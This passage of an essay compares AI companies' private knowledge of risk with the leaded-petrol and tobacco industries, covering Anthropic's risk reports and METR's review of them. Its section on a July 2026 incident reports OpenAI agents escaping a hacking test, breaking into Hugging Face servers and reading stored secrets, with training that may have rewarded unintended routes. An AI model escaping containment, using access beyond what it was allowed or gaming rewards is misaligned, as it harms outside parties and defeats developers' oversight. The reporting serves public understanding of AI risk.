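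The lapse matters more as evidence about what Anthropic knew than as a harm, since a missing filter isn't itself an injury and contractors are presumably less likely than the general public to want a bioweapon. For most of a year Anthropic believed that a safeguard was running when it wasn't, so any public statement during those months that it was running would have been an honest mistake. Anyone who later finds a false safety claim in an AI company's files will have to rule out this kind of mistake before alleging concealment.

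The report covers hacking in less depth. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that cyberattacks are not among the report's core threat models. The gap is odd because misuse by hackers is the area where Anthropic has already reported real victims.

### The agents that broke out of a test

Until July 2026, loss of control had appeared only in experiments and forecasts. That month, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit security weaknesses when the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

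OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, and Sabin (2026) summarised it in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. Reuters had already reported some of the timing, and *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?* (The News International, 2026) repeated it. In September, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026) traced related activity back to May. Together, these sources give the following sequence.

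| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's agents hijack some Hugging Face user accounts and probe the site for weaknesses. |
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI sees agents reaching the internet without permission. The test continues. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. On-call staff trace it to the agents and decide that the test need not stop. |
| About 9 July | The main attempt to leave the test environment begins. |
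| 11–13 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers. |
| 19 July | Agents get into part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. |
| 21 July | OpenAI's responsibility for the Hugging Face breach is public. |

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached a customer of Modal Labs and read 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI. The finding that alarmed people most was that OpenAI did not know for about a week that its own system had carried out the intrusion (Stimson, 2026, *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*).

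People disagree about how much this incident shows about loss of control. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete the hacking tests it had set them. On that view, the agents had no aim of their own and this was a failure of containment, much like a laboratory leak. People who worry about loss of control reply that this is the case they have been describing, in which a system pursues an assigned goal by means its developers have forbidden. OpenAI's findings give them some support. Its investigators found that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of this behaviour, because models had sometimes been rewarded after reaching an answer by an unintended route. Both sides can accept that a real company lost data, whereas the executive in Anthropic's blackmail experiment was fictional.

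*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that someone at OpenAI saw a warning sign about six weeks before the intrusion, and that someone else looked at an alert two weeks before it and let the test run. OpenAI conceded "with the benefit of hindsight" that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. This looks like negligence on the company's own account. It would be recklessness if the people who let the test run had understood that the agents might attack outsiders, or if the warning had reached executives who ignored it. OpenAI's report can't settle that because it is the company's account of its own decisions. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in August, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve its documents, so outsiders may eventually see the messages from May and June.

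OpenAI paused some model work after the breach and delayed the release of a new model called Astra. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. OpenAI later disclosed that two more models had escaped their tests, but in October it said it had found nothing close to the July incident. The disclosures may have come so close together because models at several companies became capable of this in mid-2026. Alternatively, the companies may have started looking harder after the Hugging Face breach, which would mean that earlier incidents went unnoticed.

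An unreleased OpenAI model, used only for internal research, was the main driver of the intrusion. Most public scrutiny of AI covers released products. Constantin adds that Europe's AI rules may not apply to this model at all.

### Anthropic's two versions of one report

Companies also know how quickly their models are improving, and outsiders have documented a difference between what one company wrote privately about this and what it published.

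Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports in which it rates the dangers from its models and argues for the ratings. One danger is automated research and development, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI. This injures nobody directly, but the concern is that models could improve faster than people can test them or fix their faults, which would make loss of control more likely and harder to notice in time.

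METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, reviewed this part of the February 2026 report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Much of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the models. METR noted that the survey covered only 16 people and criticised how its questions were framed. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

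In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in mid-August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Anthropic also gave METR a private version, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

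The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording therefore understated the pace where doing so was most convenient. This falls well short of what people usually mean by concealment, since Anthropic gave the less comfortable version to an outside evaluator that was free to criticise it.

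METR published a fuller study on the same day, 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, leaving out the limit to well-specified tasks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

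Staff opinion was a poor guide to how much AI sped up Anthropic's research. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days still has to wait for the computers to run it, so research as a whole can speed up by less than individual work does. Someone who later finds one of these polls in a court file could easily take it as proof that Anthropic knew its research was going 12 times faster.

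Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

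Anthropic's reason makes sense if rapid progress is dangerous, since the details could help competitors go faster too. But a company would give the same reason if the details were merely embarrassing or commercially valuable, and a reader can't tell which applies. METR had the right to disclose where Anthropic had redacted something and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material, which limits how much Anthropic could hide.

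An earlier review had stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the METR reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not see the underlying data. In the section they reviewed, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty.

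Anthropic also had one of its own models review the draft. It gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it to find anything the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted too heavily. The review took 24 minutes and began by disclosing the model's conflict of interest. An AI reviewer can read far more internal material than an outside reviewer, but Anthropic trained this one and chose what it could see.

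### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to file a registration statement (an S-1) with the US securities regulator. In early November 2026 it wrote in the filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Under the company's policy, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the redacted evidence. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress,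 rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

Anthropic's public position went from "not yet" to "may imminently" to "met" in under three months. New evidence could explain part of the change, because the company had newer models by November. Outside pressure may also have contributed, because the change to "met" came five days after METR published.

A securities filing is useful evidence because the company can be liable to investors if it is misleading. This makes it harder to dismiss as marketing, as critics often do with executives' warnings about AI. But companies also have a reason to list every risk they can think of, since shareholders have difficulty suing over a danger they were told about. An entry in the risk section of an S-1 is therefore weak evidence that a company considers a disaster likely. A statement by Anthropic that it has met its own threshold is more informative,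 because it commits the company to a claim about itself.

### Staff who want to speak

Most of what outsiders know about past industries came from documents and former employees, and for some years OpenAI discouraged its former employees from talking. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving the company had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. For many, that equity was most of their wealth. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. The company then told former staff it would not enforce the terms.

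Because of these terms, former employees' silence before May 2024 is very weak evidence that there was nothing to tell, though people sometimes cite it in the companies' defense. The terms don't show that OpenAI was hiding a particular harm, since companies in many industries ask departing staff to sign something similar.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial private information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how serious the risks are, but have only weak obligations to share it. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to tolerate public disclosure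 where no such channel works. They argued that existing whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

The letter is good evidence that insiders thought there was something to disclose, but the signatories did not say what. Six of them signed anonymously.

In December 2025 Wired reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish research on the ways AI could hurt the economy, and that members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. OpenAI answered that it had expanded its economic research. If the report is right, it describes the early stage of a pattern seen in other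 industries, in which a company pays for research and then decides which results the public sees. But the report relies on several unnamed people and one farewell message. Nobody has published any withheld findings, so it's impossible to tell whether they were alarming or merely unflattering to the company.

### What outsiders cannot see

OpenAI announced that its October 2025 update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers in real conversations about suicide and self-harm by about 65%, but it did not publish the starting rate, which is the most important missing number on present harm. The update would have left about 10% of answers unsatisfactory if the starting rate was 30%, and about 1% if it was 3%. That is a large difference when more than a million people a week have such conversations. OpenAI must know roughly what the starting rate was, because it needed that figure to calculate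 the cut. Outsiders also lack the results of the tests OpenAI ran before each release and the dates on which managers saw them, though the lawsuits may reveal these. Probably nobody, including OpenAI, knows what happened to most of the users.

For misuse, outsiders see the campaigns that companies detect and choose to publicise. They can't see how many campaigns the companies missed, or how often a filter fails unless the company notices and admits it.

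On loss of control, outsiders have a few companies' accounts of their own incidents and METR's verdict on one company, but not most of the evidence behind that verdict. METR did not request or receive access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and its study provides no direct evidence about the pace of work inside Google, Meta or SpaceX's AI division. Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the idea and credits the company for letting METR study it. He also thinks well of its risk reports, assuming Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst of what it knows. No court, regulator or legislature has had the documents to test that assumption.

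## Leaded fuel and who controlled the research

From the 1920s to the 1960s, nearly all the research on whether lead from car exhaust harmed the public came from one laboratory, funded by the companies that sold the lead. Historians have since found many of the companies' private letters, so readers can distinguish what the companies knew from what they failed to find out.

### A penny's worth of lead

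Early car engines "knocked" when part of the fuel exploded at the wrong moment, which wasted power and limited how far designers could compress the fuel. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at the General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped the knocking. The team knew of other cures, but treating a gallon with lead cost only a penny. By 1923 Midgley expected to make about $36 million a year from it, according to Kovarik's *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline* (2005). General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the chemical company DuPont made the additive, and from 1924 a joint venture called the Ethyl Corporation sold it. A 1927 advertisement in *Life* praised "Ethyl" at length without mentioning lead.

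Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" and predicted that lead dust would hang in the air of busy streets. One of the service's directors advised against a study, which might take a year, and suggested relying on the industry for data. The Surgeon General, who heads the service, then asked DuPont whether anyone had considered the danger. Midgley answered that the companies had thought about it very seriously but had no experimental data, and that the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect. Rosner and Markowitz (1985) tell this story in *A 'Gift of God'?*, using letters from the US National Archives.

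### A government study with a company veto

General Motors expected people to distrust a study it ran itself, so it paid the US Bureau of Mines to do one. The companies gained more control each time they revised the contract. In September 1923 General Motors asked the bureau not to issue its usual progress reports to the press. By June 1924 the bureau had to submit every manuscript for "comment and criticism". Two months later the bureau agreed to Ethyl's request to add "approval", which let a private company veto the findings of a government laboratory. Bureau staff left the word "lead" out of their own letters in case a newspaper got hold of them.

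In late October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant at Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and have violent spasms. Rosner and Markowitz count five dead and 35 badly poisoned out of 49 men, while Kovarik counts seven dead. Midgley blamed workers for ignoring instructions and washed his own hands in the liquid in front of reporters. About a year earlier, he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

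The day after the fifth man died, the bureau released preliminary findings that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". Its researchers had exposed animals to exhaust and reported no lead poisoning. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, was among the critics who pointed out that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate, which was the danger Clark had warned about. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel.

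### The committee and its 252 men

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought the two sides together in Washington. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had warned a month earlier that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel "before the public and the government awakens to the situation" (quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). Hamilton said it was possible to control conditions in a factory but not in the whole country. Most of the public health officials still thought it unfair to ban a useful product without proof of harm. Ethyl suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of university scientists to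 report by January.

The committee's study covered 252 men. It included 77 drivers who had used leaded petrol for about two years and 57 garage and filling-station workers who handled it. The comparison groups were 36 drivers and 21 garage workers who used ordinary petrol, and 61 men from two factories with serious exposure to lead dust. The researchers found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious outward signs of lead poisoning. In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw "no good grounds" for a ban.

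The study included no children, who turned out to be the most vulnerable, and it covered only the fuel's first years, when few cars used it. The committee also had to guess how much lead people would breathe. One member, Reed Hunt, relied on a test by Ethyl in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik argues that an engine stores lead only at first, so the test made exhaust look much cleaner than it was. He says lead levels in city air in 1961 were more than 100 times Hunt's estimate, though some of the difference must have come from heavier traffic.

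The committee warned that wider use of leaded fuel might create conditions "very different from those studied by us" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the research. According to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, many members considered the study "half baked". The public money never came, and Ethyl's own scientist took over the research.

### Kehoe's rule

That scientist was Robert Kehoe, a young doctor from the University of Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired to investigate the poisonings at its plant. At the 1925 conference he promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show "an actual danger to the public". Until then, he argued, nobody should give up such a useful product on the basis of an opinion. The historian Alan Loeb later named this position the Kehoe rule.

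Kehoe's promise was not legally enforceable, and he did not specify what would count as proof or who would pay to look for it, though the promise sounds reasonable and a company that kept it would behave better than many. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, follows Loeb and works through the two possible outcomes. If exhaust was harmless, Ethyl had been right to keep selling. If it was harmful, proving so would take decades, during which Ethyl would keep the profits and the public would suffer the injuries.

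Kehoe's position at the university made proof even less likely. The university paid him one dollar a year, and the lead industry paid the rest of his salary, built and equipped his laboratory, and financed most of his research. He was also Ethyl's medical director. Herbert Needleman writes in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998) that industry was virtually the only source of money for lead research for the next 50 years, and that most of it went to Kehoe. Needleman fought the lead companies himself and is not a neutral historian, but Kehoe said much the same in 1966, when he told a Senate committee that his laboratory had carried out most of the research on lead in the general population, with money from the makers and sellers of the additive.

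His main finding was that lead is a normal part of the human body. He had found it in Dayton workers who handled tetraethyl lead and in workers at the same plant who did not. When critics said that the plant had contaminated the second group too, he tested people in a village outside Mexico City and found lead in them as well. But the villagers were cooking in and eating from pottery that contained lead. If everybody in a study has absorbed lead, a researcher who treats the typical person as healthy will find little harm.

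Kehoe also had volunteers eat or breathe lead for months or years. He concluded that adults were safe below 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Symptoms became noticeable at that level, so his method could not find harm that a doctor would miss in an examination. He could have made both mistakes without fraud and may well have believed his results, but nobody with comparable funding was in a position to correct him.

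### A geologist finds lead everywhere

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to study lead pollution by accident. He was estimating the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites, and lead from his chemicals, laboratory air and hair kept spoiling the measurements. To keep it out, he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water. His later work on deep-sea sediment and polar ice confirmed that lead pollution was recent.

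In 1965 Clair Patterson published a paper arguing that the average American carried about 100 times as much lead as people had before industry, and was suffering "severe chronic lead insult" (quoted in Caltech's account). He replaced Robert Kehoe's term "normal" with "typical" for the level most people had and "natural" for the level they would have without pollution. He pointed out that a typical level could still be harmful.

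Kehoe, one of the journal's reviewers, considered Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology but recommended publishing the paper so that others could demolish it. Patterson later recalled that visitors from Ethyl offered him research money, and that he told them future scientists would prove they were poisoning people. His contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute then ended. The order of events is suspicious, but it comes from Patterson's own account in a 1992 letter, and he had plenty of other opponents by the time the contracts ended.

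The two men testified a week apart before Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee in June 1966. Muskie asked Kehoe whether he was certain that lead did no harm below the level that caused obvious poisoning. Kehoe replied that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive". He probably did, because industry had paid for so little research by anyone else.

Patterson had shown that people had far more lead in their bodies than was natural, but he had not measured its effects. Regulators therefore had strong reason for concern but little direct evidence of injury. When the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits in 1972, the official who wrote them struggled to find scientists willing to support them in public (*A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*). Few scientists had published research on the question.

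### The court and the meaning of "endanger"

In 1970 Congress allowed the EPA to control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health". The agency's final rule, in November 1973, cut the average lead content of gasoline in steps from 2.2 grams per gallon to half a gram. Ethyl, DuPont and other companies sued, arguing that the law required proof of actual harm, which in effect read Kehoe's rule into the statute. They won at first, but the full D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the limits, five to four, in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

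Judge J. Skelly Wright's opinion relied on the meaning of the word "endanger". A hurricane can endanger a town without hitting it, so a law that guards against danger allows officials to act before anyone is hurt. Wright also rejected Ethyl's fallback argument that harm must at least be probable, because danger depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A small chance of a terrible outcome can justify action when the same chance of a mild one would not.

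The companies also wanted the EPA to show that lead from exhaust was harmful by itself. The court responded with an example. Suppose air gives someone a blood lead level of 30 micrograms, which the court treated as harmless, and food adds another 30. The total of 60 is dangerous, yet under Ethyl's test nobody could regulate either source.

The D.C. Circuit let officials draw conclusions from incomplete data, trends and theory, but they could not act on "hunches or wild guesses" and had to explain their reasoning. The ruling also depended on how Congress had worded the law. In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, under a different law, the U.S. Supreme Court required the regulator to find a significant risk before setting a standard.

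General Motors and Standard Oil had meanwhile sold their shares in Ethyl in 1962, and from 1975 new American cars had catalytic converters, which clean exhaust but stop working if the fuel contains lead. General Motors, the additive's strongest former backer, now needed petrol without it, so science and the courts alone don't explain the phase-out.

### Needleman's teeth

Causal evidence came three years after the ruling. Blood tests mostly reflect recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years, so Needleman's team collected milk teeth from some 2,500 schoolchildren, none known to have lead poisoning. Their 1979 study compared 58 children who had high lead levels in their teeth with 100 who had low levels. The high-lead children scored about four points lower on an IQ test and did worse on tests of attention and language. Differences in family background did not explain the gap. Teachers,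 who did not know the results, also reported more behaviour problems as lead levels rose.

One observational study can't rule out every other explanation, but by 1990 Needleman and a colleague could combine 12 later studies that pointed the same way (*Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*). A later analysis pooled data from several countries and found no safe threshold, with lower IQs even in children whose blood lead had never reached 7.5 micrograms per decilitre (*Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*). Doctors in the 1960s had used 60 micrograms per decilitre as the limit for children.

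The industry attacked Needleman as well as his results. In 1982 a scientist who worked with lead companies accused him of manipulating data, which led to an inquiry. Kovarik traces a second inquiry, in 1991, to a law firm that represented Ethyl. Both inquiries cleared him.

In January 1986 the EPA limit on lead in petrol fell to a tenth of a gram per gallon. Average blood lead in American children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996, the year the US banned leaded petrol for road vehicles. In July 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. Some light aircraft still use leaded fuel.

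McFarland and colleagues (2022) estimated that leaded petrol reduced the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or about two and a half points per person (cited in *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*). The estimate is better treated as a rough indication of scale, because it depends on an assumed relationship between blood lead and IQ, and an ordinary blood test can't show whether the lead came from petrol or paint.

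### What the makers knew

The makers knew that the additive poisoned the people who produced it, so this was a case of knowing harm. Seven workers had died at the Dayton plant and at DuPont's plant in southern New Jersey before the Bayway disaster. N. P. Wescott's 1936 internal history for DuPont records that company engineers visited Bayway a month before the disaster and found its precautions "grossly inadequate". The *New York Times* later found more than 300 cases of lead poisoning at the DuPont plant over two years.

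They also knew of alternatives. In April 1925 Midgley told fellow chemists that tetraethyl lead was "the only material available" that could reduce knocking, though he had written in an engineering paper three years earlier that alcohol and benzene also reduced it. In September 1925 Howard told the head of research at General Motors that Standard Oil's own benzene blend reduced knocking at least as well as Ethyl. Kovarik found these documents, and they are good evidence of concealment because Howard's private letter contradicts the public claim Midgley had made five months earlier.

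But the alternatives had drawbacks. Alcohol had to make up 10% to 20% of the fuel, whereas a few grams of lead were enough, and benzene is also toxic. The companies could honestly have claimed that nothing else was as cheap.

It is harder to establish whether they knew that ordinary exhaust harmed the public. Kovarik thinks the low estimates of exposure were deliberate, and some letters suggest he is right. Frederick Flinn, who was studying the question for Ethyl, wrote in confidence in May 1925 that he was "convinced that there is some hazard". Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and a paid consultant to Ethyl, prepared an unsigned editorial for a public health journal that vouched for the fuel's "complete safety". Privately he sympathised with a colleague who wanted to keep lead away from the general public, but he thought human progress could not go on under such restrictions.

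These letters show that consultants had doubts, which is weaker than showing that company leaders knew. Independent scientists saw no grounds for a ban in 1926, and researchers had no convincing evidence that low exposure lowered children's IQ until 1979 (*Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*). Recklessness is the fairer charge for the 1920s, because the companies sold the fuel without first testing it, even though specialists had warned them. The companies' position was much weaker after Patterson's paper, and Ethyl was still fighting the EPA a decade later. Thousands of pages of company files may remain unreleased, so this point stays "unknown" until historians can read them.

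### Applying the test to AI companies

| Feature | Leaded petrol | AI companies | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of research | One industry laboratory produced most of the evidence for 40 years | Companies control data on users and unreleased models, but outsiders can test released ones | Partial match |
| Burden of proof | Sales continued until others could prove harm | Companies mostly decide for themselves when to stop, and sometimes act before there is proof | Partial match |
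| Public reassurance | The makers called exhaust safe | Several chief executives warn of catastrophe | Mismatch on loss of control |
| Choice | Everyone breathed the exhaust | Users choose, but victims of misuse or loss of control do not | Partial match |
| Causal evidence | Arrived 56 years after sales began | Little so far on injury to users | Unknown |
| Substitute | Refiners already sold some | None that does the same range of work | Mismatch |

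Control of research is the most important part of the comparison because it is clearly connected to the outcome in the lead case. Kehoe's mistakes lasted because almost nobody else had the money to repeat his measurements. AI companies have no such monopoly on research into their released models, which thousands of researchers can test for the price of a subscription. But outsiders see only what a company shows them about its unreleased models, internal incidents and what happens to its users. Ethyl's veto over the Bureau of Mines went further than Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence, since METR could disclose that the redactions existed.

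Kehoe's rule is a fair comparison when an AI company treats the absence of proven harm as a reason to carry on. OpenAI's on-call staff did something like this in June 2026 when they traced suspicious activity to the company's own agents and let the test continue. Anthropic did the opposite with Claude Opus 4, adding safeguards against biological weapons because it could not rule out the danger. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that older industries generally cast doubt on evidence of harm, while AI companies dwell on potential future risks. But a company can talk about future catastrophe while demanding proof of injuries today.

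One lead industry argument also applies to AI. In 1975 J. F. Cole, who defended the additive, wrote that nobody can ever be certain a substance is completely safe, so demanding proof of safety would stop almost everything. Wright's opinion asks whether there is a significant risk, which requires neither proof of safety nor proof of harm. For loss of control, people would still disagree about whether experiments and a few escaped agents are enough to show such a risk. Waiting for proof of harm is also a worse policy for loss of control than it was for lead. Blood lead fell when lead came out of petrol, but the proof of loss of control might be the disaster itself.

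The phase-out is a poor guide to how governments could make AI safer. Refiners could remove the lead and still sell petrol that did the same job. AI developers have no equivalent ingredient to remove, because the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones customers pay for.

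## Tobacco and the denial of proven harm

Cigarette makers could not remove the harmful ingredient as refiners had removed lead, because the smoke that delivers nicotine also delivers the tar that causes cancer. Instead, they publicly denied the harm for more than forty years. Lawsuits forced them to open millions of pages of their files, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled on what they had known. No other industry has left such a full record of its private knowledge. Historians of leaded petrol, for example, have to piece the story together from scattered letters.

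### What researchers had found by 1953

In May 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published a study of 605 American men with lung cancer. They found that 96.5% had been moderately heavy to chain smokers for many years, compared with 73.7% of other male hospital patients. In September the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer with 649 similar men in hospital for other reasons. Two of the cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 in the other group.

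Neither study could settle the matter alone. Sick people may misremember how much they smoked, and some hidden trait might both incline people to smoke and give them cancer. Experiments could rule out such explanations. In 1953 Wynder and Graham's team painted cigarette tar on the backs of mice, and 44% of the mice developed cancers. By the end of that year researchers had published at least five studies of smoking in human populations, according to *The United States Government's Racketeering Lawsuit against the Cigarette Industry* (Gottlieb, Sweda and Guardino, 2005).

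The tobacco companies were following the same published research. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the literature for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. The Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States* adds that by January 1954 the companies had documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke. So their scientists took the danger seriously, though a chemist's survey doesn't show what the company presidents believed.

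### The Frank Statement

In December 1953 the presidents of Philip Morris, Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco met to plan a response, and they hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. The companies agreed not to compete by advertising safer cigarettes. The D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), quotes Hill and Knowlton's planning memo, under which no company would claim that filters or special tobacco made its brand less likely "to cause you-know-what".

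On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. They wrote that nobody had proved that smoking caused lung cancer, that they believed their products were not harmful, and that people's health was a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also promised to pay for independent research.

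It is debatable how much of this was a lie at the time. A lawyer for Brown & Williamson later told the court that the executives who met in 1953 had no intention of defrauding anybody, and some independent scientists still thought the question open. That excuse weakened as Britain's Medical Research Council concluded in 1957 that smoking caused lung cancer and the US Surgeon General did so in 1964, but the companies kept to their position. Reynolds advertised that the link between smoking and disease was "an open controversy" twenty-eight years after its scientists had called the presence of carcinogens in cigarettes "now well established".

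### Nicotine, light cigarettes and the doubt memo

When tobacco companies denied that smoking causes cancer, they were mostly denying published evidence, such as Doll and Hill's research, but they had private knowledge about nicotine. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote in a confidential memo that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The Surgeon General did not conclude that nicotine is addictive until 1988.

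The companies also understood "light" cigarettes better than regulators did. Smokers who switched to a low-tar brand took deeper or more frequent puffs, or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers, until they got their usual dose of nicotine, and they took in more tar as a result. A 1978 memo at British American Tobacco described this behavior. William Farone, a scientist at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that his supervisors tried to keep the company from acknowledging it in public. Meanwhile the industry sold these brands to smokers who were worried about their health and might otherwise have quit.

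The industry's most famous sentence, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 Brown & Williamson marketing proposal. Its author thought doubt was the best way to compete with the facts already in people's minds. The proposal then advises sticking to well-documented facts, a passage critics seldom quote. The author was proposing to create doubt by choosing among true statements, a tactic a fact-checker would miss. The memo is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, and weaker than the payments, because it is one proposal from one company.

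### How the companies paid for doubt

John Hill, the head of Hill and Knowlton, persuaded the tobacco company presidents that funding science would serve them better than attacking it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research ten years later. Sugar companies had already created a foundation in 1943 to pay for research that would help them, and the committee's associate scientific director came from that foundation (*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*).

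The council had distinguished scientific advisers and gave real grants. In 1986 it boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 published papers. But most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, according to earlier studies of the industry's files cited in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. Lawyers usually made the funding decisions, and they turned down proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous. They favored basic research on how cancer develops and on other possible causes, such as keeping pet birds.

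This could work without anyone faking an experiment. A funder that pays only for studies of other causes of disease will collect honest papers, none of which identifies smoking as the cause. The grants themselves were also useful. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

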